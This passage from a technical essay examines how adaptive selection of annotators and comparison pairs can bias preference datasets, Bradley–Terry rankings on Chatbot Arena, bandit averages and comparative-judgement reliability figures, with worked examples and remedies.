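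The clearest reduction in labels came on a dataset of 990 chatbot conversations, each with safety judgements from about 73 people. Asking one annotator at a time needed 30% to 38% fewer labels than using the full dataset. Choosing annotators at random already needed 37% fewer, so most of the reduction had little to do with how annotators were selected. On the other two datasets, which had only three or four labels per item, choosing annotators had no clear advantage over collecting every available label for the selected items.

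The rules also changed how divided people appeared to be. By the end, random choice had reproduced the true level of disagreement for 64% of the conversations. The figure was 57% for the rule that favoured the rarest label and only 17% for the rule that favoured the most unusual annotators, mostly because that rule overstated disagreement. It helped the model predict the judgements of the tenth of annotators for whom it otherwise performed worst, but matched overall opinion less well. Someone who reused its data could learn a lot about unusual views but would badly misjudge how common they are.

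A more recent method keeps the information needed to correct this. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, have a language model rate every text and spend the human budget mainly on groups whose ratings it predicts badly. They start with a random sample and mix some uniform sampling into every later batch, so no group's probability falls to zero. Their final estimates use the selection probabilities to undo the unequal sampling. With GPT-5.2 as the language model, the results over 20 trials were:

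| Task and sampling | Labels from people aged 50+ | Error for people aged 50+ | Average error, all age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, uniform | 9.2 | 13.63 | 6.35 |
| Politeness, adaptive | 12.2 | 11.23 | 7.10 |
| Offensiveness, uniform | 21.6 | 5.64 | 3.86 |
| Offensiveness, adaptive | 25.8 | 5.24 | 6.04 |

Errors are in percentage points. The estimates for older people improved, but the average across age groups got worse because the extra labels came out of a fixed budget. The data are ratings of single texts, and the samples are very small.

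### When comparison and annotator are selected together

Joint selection creates a problem that checking prompts and people separately can miss. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the best annotator for a given comparison is the one with the largest value of β²p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins. Three annotators with different β values would compare as follows:

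| Score gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (near-tie) | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| 2 (fairly clear) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The near-tie goes to the annotator rated most reliable, and the clearer comparison goes to the annotator rated in the middle. If the reliability estimates partly measure closeness to majority taste, people with majority tastes will judge most of the contested comparisons.

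Suppose every comparison is between a cautious answer and a direct one. Group A labels the contested questions and group B labels the routine ones. The table shows how often the cautious answer wins.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | no labels | 80% |
| Contested questions | 50% | no labels |

Perhaps the groups agree and preferences are more evenly split on contested questions, in which case B would also choose the cautious answer 50% of the time on those. Or perhaps the type of question makes no difference and A likes direct answers more than B does, in which case B would choose the cautious answer 80% of the time. If the population is half A and half B, its true preference for caution on contested questions is 50% under the first explanation and 65% under the second. Both fit the data perfectly, and ten thousand more labels assigned in the same way would not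 show which is right.

If group B labelled a hundred randomly chosen contested questions, that would be enough to tell these two explanations apart, because the standard error would be at most five percentage points. If the groups might differ more on some kinds of question than on others, group A also needs to label some routine questions.

Reliability adds a further ambiguity, because the answers depend only on β multiplied by the score gap. A 73% win rate could come from a gap of one point and β = 1, or from a gap of two points and β = 0.5. Analysts therefore need a convention to fix the scale. Xie and colleagues suggest setting the average reliability to 1. In the PRISM experiment, Liu and colleagues set every group's β to 1 on one of the 22 topics. This assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic, and a wrong assumption can distort the estimates for the other topics.

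Overlap uses money that could have paid for labels on new comparisons. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets of 50,000 labels, one with a single label for each of 50,000 prompts and the other with ten for each of 5,000. The dataset with more prompts produced an automated judge that better predicted how opinion divides. However, the training method also differed between the datasets, and the labels came from a language model playing different personas, so this is weak evidence about human annotators. It is at most a reason to keep the overlap small, and the example above needs only a small overlap.

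A statistical model does not fully replace overlap either. If a group never labelled an item, NUTMEG can fill in the missing label using that group's answers on other items that the remaining groups labelled the same way. This assumes that the groups' labels are independent, which Ivey and colleagues acknowledge is often false. They left out the filled-in labels when they trained models on real data, to avoid adding noise.

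### Auditing the annotators

The audit needs every individual label, not just the majority verdict, with a pseudonymous identifier for the person who gave it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends releasing preference data in this form, along with background information about annotators, which would also let later users weight people to match a population. It cites an analysis that found that, after 2022, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on annotators' backgrounds or training. The auditor will often have to ask for five things:

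- **Labels per person.** The number of annotators in a dataset's description may include many who labelled only a handful of comparisons.
- **The share held by the busiest tenth.** Suppose 200 people gave 20,000 labels, and the busiest 20 gave 60% of them. If work is even within each set of people, the dataset is about as concentrated as one from 53 equally active people. (This is one divided by the sum of everyone's squared shares.)
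- **A table of group by topic.** Each cell should show the number of people as well as the number of labels, since 400 labels from two people say little about a group. A separate table for each round will show whether the mix changed as the work got harder.
- **Comparisons labelled by several groups.** These need counting within each topic, because plenty of overlap on cooking questions does not help with medical ones.
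- **Rejected and departed annotators.** The useful details are how many there were in each group, when they left, why, and what they had answered.

The collector should also explain how comparisons were chosen to be labelled by more than one person. If a comparison got a second label only when the first looked surprising, the overlap is itself an adaptive sample and will exaggerate disagreement. A small overlap chosen at random is more useful than a large one selected this way.

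If group information is missing, the auditor can infer groups from the annotators' answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree with each other and models each cluster's perspective. This method relies on annotators having labelled the same items, so it works poorly on a dataset where only one person judged each comparison. The clusters also may not match age, nationality or any other category that a later user cares about.

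The labels of rejected annotators are worth checking if the collector kept them. Careless annotators should contradict themselves on repeated questions and make mistakes on questions with obvious answers. If the rejected annotators instead answer consistently, get the obvious questions right and agree with one another on matters of taste, the screening has probably removed a point of view, and the simplest fix is to restore their labels. To study annotators who left on their own, the auditor can compare each group's share of the workforce in the first and last rounds, and check whether departures rose after the harder batches.

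## When fitted scores depend on which pairs were compared

An uneven dataset can still give correct scores. If the choice of each pair depended only on recorded data and the preference model is correct, an analyst can fit the model as if the list of comparisons had been fixed in advance. Adaptive collection often meets the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet. When the model is wrong, two collectors who ask the same people about the same responses can get different rankings because they compared different pairs.

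### When selection can be ignored

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out when an analyst may ignore the process that made some data missing. Here, the missing data are the comparisons that nobody labelled. For methods based on the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to the recorded answers, the data must be "missing at random". For comparisons, this means that, given the recorded data, the chance of labelling a pair does not depend on what the answer would have been. The settings of the selection rule must also be distinct from the scores that the analyst wants to estimate.

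Writing out the likelihood shows why this is enough. Each label contributes two factors:

(chance of choosing this pair, given the record so far) × (chance of this answer, given the pair and the scores)

The scores appear only in the second factor. If the rule had a 30% chance of choosing A and B next, then 0.3 multiplies the likelihood of every possible set of scores, and the best-fitting set stays the same. The same is true if the rule was certain to choose A and B. So the analyst doesn't need to know the selection probabilities.

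This covers the fitted scores but not their error bars. Rubin gives a stricter condition for inferring how an estimate would vary if someone repeated the collection, and adaptive collection violates it because earlier answers influence which pairs are compared next. Even with a correct model, scores from small samples can be biased.

The requirement about recorded data is also easy to break. Suppose a collector tends to pick models A and B for difficult prompts but doesn't save the prompts. Difficulty then affects both the choice of pair and the answer, and the dataset can't be used to separate the two effects. Deleting labels because of how they came out causes a similar problem. Since September 2025, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) has removed votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This may well improve the ranking, but whether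 a vote is kept then depends partly on its outcome.

A new way of collecting votes can introduce new biases. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons partway through. The prompts were longer and harder. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the organisation whose model had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry fit. Without the second term, the fitted scores would have included the organisation's advantage as if it were due to the models themselves.

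In other respects Arena is a favourable case. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out, the platform picks the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors cannot steer towards a favourite or vote on reputation. Under the rule Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, the platform drew each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow that pair's confidence interval. This probability depends only on earlier votes.

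### What happens when the model is wrong

Because the Bradley–Terry model gives each item a single score, its log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C about 69% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this pattern. When they don't, no set of scores can match all the win rates, and the fitted scores are a compromise that weights each pair by how often the collector sampled it.

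Suppose 60% of a population rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The table shows the best Bradley–Terry fit for three ways of dividing a very large number of labels among the pairs, with C's score set to zero.

| Share of labels for A–B, A–C and B–C | Scores of A, B and C | Predicted: A beats B | Predicted: A beats C | Predicted: B beats C |
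|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 1.24, 1.55, 0 | 42% | 78% | 82% |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.41, 0, 0 | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 47.5%, 47.5%, 5% | 0.59, 0.36, 0 | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| True win rates | | 60% | 60% | 100% |

These figures can be checked because the best fit predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had. If each pair is compared once, A wins on average 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 of its two comparisons, and the fit predicts 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.2. C wins 0.4 + 0 = 0.4, and the fit predicts 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.4. The totals match even though each of the three fitted win rates is off by about 18 percentage points.

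With equal sampling, B ranks first. But an uncertainty rule would soon stop selecting the B–C pair, since everyone agrees on it, and then A ranks first while B and C tie. The rule satisfies Rubin's condition because it uses only recorded answers. Collecting a million more labels in the same way would not change the result. The usual checks of fit would not detect the error either, because the model reproduces both 60% win rates exactly. The model is wrong only about the pair missing from the data, predicting that B beats C 50% of the time when the true rate is 100%.

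If A–B and A–C share the remaining labels equally, B overtakes A only when B–C makes up more than one-seventh of the comparisons, so giving B–C 5% of the labels leaves A in the lead. Weighting the labels can recover the scores that equal sampling would have produced if the dataset includes that 5%, but not if it has no B–C labels.

The choice of pairs would not matter if the model were correct. If the true scores of A, B and C were 1.24, 1.55 and 0, A would beat B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. Fitting the model to those two figures alone would correctly predict that B beats C 82% of the time.

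Either A or B could reasonably be ranked first. A would win a majority vote against each of its rivals, while B has the higher average win rate, 70% against A's 60%. The person using the ranking should have chosen between these criteria, but the selection rule did so instead. Chiang and colleagues avoid this by stating in advance that every pairing counts equally. They also use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. These measure the uncertainty in scores fitted under a particular weighting of the pairings, but don't show whether the user wanted that weighting.

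If the model is wrong and the fit ignores unequal sampling, different ways of choosing pairs can produce different rankings from the same preferences, even with unlimited data (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

This can happen even when people agree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that each response usually appears in only one comparison, so a reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. Suppose a very simple reward model uses only length, and 200-word answers beat both 100-word and 400-word answers 75% of the time. The model learns to add 1.10 points for every extra hundred words if it is trained only on pairs of 100 and 200 words, but to subtract 0.55 if it is trained only on pairs of 200 and 400 words. Real reward models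 are far more flexible and could learn that people like medium-length answers, but only if the dataset contains enough of both kinds of pair.

### Hidden differences between annotators

In the A–B–C example, every person has a clear and consistent ranking. The model fails because it pools two groups without data on who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the judgement but isn't given to the model as an input. Examples are the annotator's identity and the instruction the annotator was following. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains some comparisons that people judged for helpfulness and others that they judged for harmlessness, and a model trained on the combined rows has no input showing which standard applied.

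The Bradley–Terry model can be correct even when annotators disagree. Sun and colleagues show that this holds if each response has one underlying value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between these biases follow the same standard logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) for every pair. These conditions describe people who vary around a shared opinion, not people split into two camps. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even if each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general describe the mixture.

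Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and uniformly random pairs, the fit ranks items by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an item to the alternatives. In the example, the averages over the two rivals are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C, which is the order that equal sampling produced.

Their proof depends on pairs being drawn uniformly at random, which is not how adaptive collection draws them. Shirali and colleagues show that when some responses are sampled more often than others, the fitted order follows each response's win rate against the mix of alternatives the collector sampled. Their results are for direct preference optimization, but they note that similar conclusions hold for reward models.

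In their example, one group gives responses A, B and C scores of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. If C makes up 2% of the sample, and A and B are equally common, B ranks first. If C makes up 4%, A ranks first. The two groups' preferences between A and B almost cancel out, with A winning 49.8% of the time, so their results against C can decide the order. A beats C 57% of the time, and B beats C 52% of the time. Because A and B are nearly tied to begin with, the example shows that a small change in sampling can reverse a ranking, but not that it often will.

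Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal using survey answers from 5,101 Americans about whether they would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for each answer among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. When every answer was equally common as an alternative, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although it ranked second or third in each group. Shifting a fifth of the probability between alternatives put a different answer first. The respondents did not compare pairs, so this result is calculated from their opinions under an assumed model of choice.

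Rules that choose pair by pair can skew the data further, because different responses are compared with different sets of alternatives. In the dataset that skips B–C, B and C are each compared only with A. Changing who labels the comparisons can also alter the fit, since it changes the 60/40 split between the groups.

### Related models on Chatbot Arena

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for misspecification in 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They expected the Bradley–Terry model to fail for closely related language models. Two versions of the same model give similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ, and the better version should win more consistently than expected from the overall scores.

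To test this, they kept one score per model but multiplied the score gap between two models by a number that depended on how the models were related. They fixed this multiplier at 1 for unrelated models. The main results exclude ties and model pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes.

| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
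| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Among the size pairs, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

The size of the effect for versions depends on how ties are handled, since ties are more common between related models. When Bakshi and colleagues used a model that includes all ties, the version multiplier fell to 1.21, while the other two hardly changed. A smaller set of about 136,000 votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these are clearly above 1, but the sample is too small to estimate any one of them precisely.

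Yet correcting for it barely changes the leaderboard. The largest change was 8 Elo points, or about one percentage point in win rate between evenly matched models, and no two versions or sizes of a model swapped places. The effect is small because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. Someone who uses Arena to rank models can therefore mostly ignore this problem. It matters more to a lab that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one, because the uncorrected scores put those odds about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale. A company that mainly compares successive versions of its own model would also have few comparisons between unrelated models to stabilize its scores.

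The study also relies on the argument that selection can be ignored. Restricting the analysis to pairs with at least 50 votes could favour certain results, since Arena decided which pairs got more votes partly from earlier outcomes. Bakshi and colleagues reply that the likelihood remains valid because the sampling "depends only on votes already observed". Their argument holds only if both conditions given at the start of this discussion are met.

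The description of the sampling is incomplete because sampling depends on launch dates as well as votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, allows extra sampling of new and leading models. Arena says it shows the best models more often to improve the user experience. This is harmless if the date affects only which models appear. If voters' tastes also change over time, the date affects their answers too, and the scoring model has to account for it. Bakshi and colleagues tested for this by giving every model a separate score each week, and the multipliers stayed at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so timing is an unlikely explanation. Outsiders cannot confirm the whole selection process from the public votes, because Arena releases only part of its data and *The Leaderboard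 Illusion* (2025) documented private testing on the site.

The second condition is less likely to hold. The likelihood argument applies to the adjusted model only if that model, including its multipliers, describes the votes correctly. In the 2024 data, the results varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes with fixed probabilities would, so the model is probably still missing something. For plain Bradley–Terry scores, the study's findings undermine the argument by showing that the model is wrong.

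Hidden differences between voters may be part of the cause. If some voters like a trait that a family of models shares and others dislike it, the family's ratings will rise and fall together from voter to voter, and pooled votes will show the same pattern. The Arena data cannot separate this effect from that of voters paying closer attention to small differences.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to reward models, which often learn from pairs of responses by the same language model. Bakshi and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for such pairs in a dataset of people's preferences between summaries, but they could not establish the effect using the training portion alone.

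### Two tests for a dataset

If the model is correct, fitting it to different sets of pairs should give the same scores, apart from random variation. You can test this by splitting the comparisons by some characteristic, fitting each part separately with the same item's score set to zero, and checking whether the other items' scores differ by more than their confidence intervals allow. In the A–B–C example, dropping B–C moves A from second place to first. For votes between models, Arena-Rank, an open-source package from LMArena (the company behind Arena), computes scores and confidence intervals in a few lines of code.

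The most useful splits are those the selection rule is likely to have affected:

- Pairs that the selector predicted would be close, against pairs with a clear predicted winner.
- Early against late rounds.
- Related against unrelated source models.
- Groups of annotators, if the dataset identifies them. In the example, the larger group alone would rank the responses A, B, C and the smaller one B, C, A.

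The split must not use the answers that will be fitted. For example, selecting pairs with observed win rates near 50% will shrink the score gaps even if nothing is wrong. Each part also needs enough overlap for chains of comparisons to link all its items, since otherwise their scores have no common scale.

The other test compares the direct win rate between two items with the rate implied by a shared opponent. Suppose A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The log-odds of these win rates are 0.85 and 0.41, so A's implied log-odds against B are 0.44, or a win rate of 61%. If A beats B in 80% of their direct comparisons, a single score per item can't fit all three win rates.

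One such triangle is rarely conclusive. With 100 votes on each of three evenly matched pairs, the difference between the direct and implied rates has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so a discrepancy of 15 points could easily be chance. Bakshi and colleagues therefore pooled many pairs. For every two models with at least three shared opponents, they averaged the implied log-odds, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and then plotted the direct log-odds against them. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, the slope would be 1. They found slopes of 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

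Reward model datasets contain few triangles because most responses appear in only one comparison. An analyst can instead group responses, for example by source model, and treat each group as an item. This works best within one topic, because otherwise a mismatch may only mean that different pairs of models answered different kinds of prompts.

Both tests can miss problems with pairs that nobody compared. The dataset that skips B–C contains no triangle, and its two win rates fit perfectly. The only remedy is to collect some of the missing labels, perhaps only a few. If ten randomly chosen people compared B with C, all ten would choose B. If the model's prediction of 50% were right, that would happen only about once in a thousand tries.

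Measuring a particular win rate takes more labels than detecting such a large error. In simulations based on their Arena results, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes between two related models gave their win rate to within roughly three percentage points. When they added votes against other opponents instead, the estimate stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many they added.

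## Why adaptive sampling biases averages and inflates reliability

Adaptive collection can distort results even when the preference model is correct. Random error in early data affects what the selection rule collects next, and therefore how much later data there is to correct that error.

### Averages that come out too low

Suppose a chatbot's true win rate against a fixed reference model is 50%. A collector compares the two once, then again only if the chatbot wins.

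| Result | Chance | Observed win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loses | 50% | 0% |
| Wins, then loses | 25% | 50% |
| Wins twice | 25% | 100% |

The expected observed win rate is 0.25 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 37.5%, although every comparison was an even contest. A second comparison tends to bring the average back towards 50% after a first win, but no second comparison follows a first loss, so the average stays at zero.

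The error also depends on how the analyst averages. If the collector did this with 1,000 such chatbots, the data would contain about 1,500 comparisons and 750 wins, so the pooled win rate would be 50%, which is correct. The average of the 1,000 separate win rates would be 37.5%, because a chatbot with one comparison counts as much as a chatbot with two. Pooling works here only because all the chatbots are equally good. If they weren't, the better ones would get more comparisons and raise the pooled win rate.

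Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the error:

bias = −(covariance of the observed average and the number of observations) / (expected number of observations)

In the example, the bias is −0.1875/1.5, or −12.5 percentage points. The formula can also give a positive bias. If the collector repeated the comparison only after a loss, the expected observed win rate would be 62.5%.

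Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the expected average of every option is at or below its true value if the sampling rule meets two conditions. First, if the rule would choose an option with a given average, it would also choose it with a higher average, all else being equal. Second, when the rule doesn't choose an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it chooses. An option's expected average equals its true value only if its own results don't affect how often the rule chooses it.

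Several standard algorithms for finding the best option meet both conditions, including the greedy rule, which always picks the option with the highest average so far. In simulations with 8 to 40 draws, Nie, Tian and colleagues found biases between −0.25 and −0.37 for observations with a standard deviation of 1. The bias nearly disappeared in long runs when some choices were random. With the greedy rule, it was still about −0.2 after 1,000 draws, because an option that started badly might never be tried again.

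This theorem covers ratings of single responses, or win rates against a fixed opponent. It does not directly cover options compared with each other, because one option's win is another's loss. Many preference-collection rules also violate the first condition. For example, a rule that selects near-ties can drop an item because it has won too often.

Shin and colleagues add that the theorem applies to an option and a sample size fixed in advance. If the collector keeps comparing the 50% chatbot and stops after its first win, the expected observed win rate is 69%. Reporting only the best performer also inflates the observed rate. If ten chatbots each have a true win rate of 50% and get 100 comparisons, the highest observed rate will be about 58% on average. Real projects often combine adaptive sampling with a flexible stopping point and a focus on the winners, so the net bias could be upward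 or downward.

One remedy is to collect two labels each time, using the first to guide selection and only the second to estimate the average. The second labels are unbiased because they never influenced what the collector did. However, this leaves half the labels out of the estimate, and in the short simulations by Nie, Tian and colleagues the mean squared error rose by between 1% and 35%. Someone who inherits a dataset can do this only if it already contains labels that the selector never used, such as second opinions collected for quality control.

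### Why ordinary confidence intervals can fail

Early luck affects the precision of each estimate as well as its bias. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of two equally good options. The trial splits the first half of the observations evenly at random, then assigns 90% of the second half to whichever option is ahead. With 1,000 observations, the early leader gets about 700 and the other about 300.

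Over many repetitions, an option's average is therefore much more precise in some runs than in others, and the imprecise averages tend to be low. This makes the distribution of averages lopsided, while ordinary confidence intervals assume a bell curve. In this example, the average is too low by slightly less than a fifth of its standard deviation. This bias is small, but more data doesn't shrink it relative to the standard deviation, because both fall at the same rate.

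*Inference for Batched Bandits* (Zhang, Janson and Murphy, 2020) shows that ordinary confidence intervals for the difference between two options work in large samples if each option's share of the observations settles at a predictable value. With common algorithms, this happens when one option is clearly better, provided that the algorithm keeps trying both. When the options are tied, the shares vary by chance from run to run, so the estimated difference doesn't follow a bell curve, however large the sample.

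Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem. In simulations of Thompson sampling over 25 batches, 95% intervals contained the true difference less than 95% of the time when that difference was small compared with the noise. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the recorded rows, fails for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues propose estimating the difference between two options separately in each batch, dividing it by its standard error, and combining the results. Selection probabilities are fixed within a batch, so the usual theory applies. The method needs enough observations of both options in every batch. Weighted estimators can also give valid confidence intervals if the collector saved the selection probabilities.

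Some adaptive rules avoid this problem. Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule depended much more on how many votes a pair already had than on who won them, so the shares probably settle even for tied models. A rule that keeps sending votes to the current leader is more worrying.

### How pairing similar items stretches a scale

When items are compared with each other, early luck can push the best and worst scores too far apart. Suppose 100 responses are all equally good, and after five rounds of random pairing, the luckier half have won 65% of their comparisons against the unluckier half. The Bradley–Terry model then puts the two halves 0.62 points apart.

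With 15 more rounds of random pairing, the lucky half would win about 50% of the new comparisons between the halves. Its overall win rate would fall to about 54%, and the gap would shrink to 0.15 points. But if the rule pairs only responses with similar records, it will compare responses only within each half, so the gap between the halves stays at 0.62 points no matter how many rounds follow. The same thing then happens within each half, spreading the scores further.

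This is consistent with Rubin's result about ignoring the selection rule. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) explains that the same answers give the same scores under either kind of pairing, but adaptive pairing is more likely to produce answers that lead to extreme scores. If two strong, evenly matched items meet, one has to win, and it then gets a very high score for beating a strong opponent. Enough repeat comparisons would correct this, but most projects can't collect that many.

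### Measuring reliability with a stretched scale

Much of the evidence comes from schools. In adaptive comparative judgement, judges look at two pieces of student work and choose the better one, while software selects pairs of similar estimated quality. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes how a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the method between 2004 and 2010. The first four rounds used Swiss pairing, which chess tournaments use to match competitors with the same number of wins. Later rounds used Bradley–Terry scores to choose pairs, with a target gap of 0.67 points, so that the stronger piece would win about two times in three.

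The usual measure of success is scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in the scores reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

In the Goldsmiths trial of 357 design portfolios, the standard deviation of the scores was 4.45 times their typical standard error, which gave a reliability of 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95. Judges had compared fewer than 6% of the possible pairs.

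The formula overestimates reliability when the scale stretches, because it counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report simulations in which adaptive pairing produced reliabilities above 0.8 from random data. If judges choose at random, the scores contain no information about quality and the true reliability is zero.

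Critics objected that these simulations didn't resemble real judging, so Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran an experiment with English essays. Eighteen examiners compared 150 essays using adaptive pairing (about 14 judgements per essay), and sixteen others compared the same essays using random pairing (about 13 per essay). The adaptive group also compared nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays, as a check that didn't depend on adaptive pairing.

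| Source of the estimate | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Adaptive study, as reported by the usual formula | 0.97 |
| All-play-all comparisons | 0.82 |
| Random pairing | 0.70 |

A reliability of 0.97 implies that 3% of the variation in scores is noise, while 0.82 implies 18%. The corrected figure is still higher than the one for random pairing, so adaptive pairing may have helped. But the two studies used different examiners, and the adaptive one collected slightly more judgements. The scores from random pairing also correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays by the same students. The adaptive scores were no more valid by this test, despite their much higher reported reliability.

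Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the data and found that the adaptive study's scale was stretched. The study's original scores had a standard deviation of 4.65, compared with 1.52 when all the comparisons were combined. For two essays one standard deviation apart, the adaptive scale predicts that the better essay will win 99% of the time, while the combined scale predicts 82%.

*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) lists disagreement between raters about the items' underlying quality as another case where the formula may overestimate reliability. It suggests about 41 comparisons per item as a general guideline, though the number depends partly on how many items there are and how much they differ.

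### Correcting the scores

Analysts often add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry fit to pull extreme scores inwards. Without one, an item that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. Hamilton and Tawn tested four penalties on simulated assessments of 100 items over 20 rounds, with every item compared once per round. They used three distributions of true scores, each with random and Swiss pairing, and ran 1,000 simulations for each of the six combinations.

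All four penalties worked well with random pairing. With Swiss pairing, strong items scored too high and weak items too low. Only the α-adjustment kept the overall spread close to the true one, although it left some bias at the extremes.

The "ε-adjustment", the default in software that many school studies use, penalizes an item according to the share of its comparisons it has won. Swiss pairing gives strong items strong opponents, so an excellent item may win only 10 of its 20 comparisons, in which case the ε-adjustment has no effect on it. The α-adjustment depends instead on the item's predicted win rate against all the other items. If that rate is 90%, an α of 0.3 takes away the equivalent of 0.24 wins. In effect, the α-adjustment adds a tiny fraction of an imaginary win in each direction between every two items, including pairs that the pairing rule never selected.

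The essay data gave a similar result. This table shows the standard deviation of the scores under each method. The combined data are the best guide to the true spread because they contain far more judgements per essay.

| Penalty | Adaptive study | Random study | Combined data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not finite | 1.52 |
| Firth's general bias reduction | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
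| Imaginary average opponent | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The adaptive study needed a setting of 0.5, which seems to shrink the scores from random pairing too much. There is no single correct value, so Hamilton and Tawn also developed a bootstrap correction that reruns the collection process:

1. Fit the scores to the real data.
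2. Treat those scores as true and simulate a new assessment. Keep the real first-round pairs, which no answers influenced, and let the selection rule choose the rest from the simulated answers.
3. Fit scores to the simulated answers.
4. Repeat many times and calculate how far each item's average simulated score is from the score in step 1.
5. Subtract that difference from the original score.

For example, if an item's original score is 3.0 and its simulated scores average 3.8, the process seems to add about 0.8, so the corrected score is 2.2. With 40 simulated assessments per correction, the method removed nearly all the bias under Swiss pairing, whichever penalty the first fit used. It also gives confidence intervals and, unlike the ordinary bootstrap, reproduces how early answers change later pairs.

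The correction assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right, because it uses that model to simulate answers. It also requires knowing the exact selection rule. Hamilton and Tawn could not apply it to the essay data because the pairing algorithm's specification was unavailable. When the selection rule is unknown, they tentatively recommend the α-adjustment, set to 0.5.

### The developers' response

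Digital Assess, the company behind the Goldsmiths software, found signs of the problem in its own work. According to Kimbell, two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays with a reported reliability of 0.95, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.64. If the reliability figure had been accurate and the teams had applied the same standards, the correlation should also have been about 0.95. Earlier studies of mathematics work found closer agreement, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 and reliabilities around 0.9.

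Two of the company's researchers, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, then simulated the algorithm with 100 items over 40 rounds. As Kimbell reports, they confirmed that it inflated reliability, especially in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. But they also found that with expert judges who could easily tell the items apart, adaptive pairing reached a given level of true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

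Their solution was to make the algorithm less adaptive. It would pair only items separated by a minimum gap, set between 1.5 and 2.5 points, and users would not rely on the reliability figure until round 15 for a minimum of 1.5, or round 12 for 2.5. Wider gaps make each comparison less informative. The stronger item should win 82% of the time at 1.5 points and 92% at 2.5, so these comparisons provide only about 60% and 28% as much information, respectively, as one between equally strong items.

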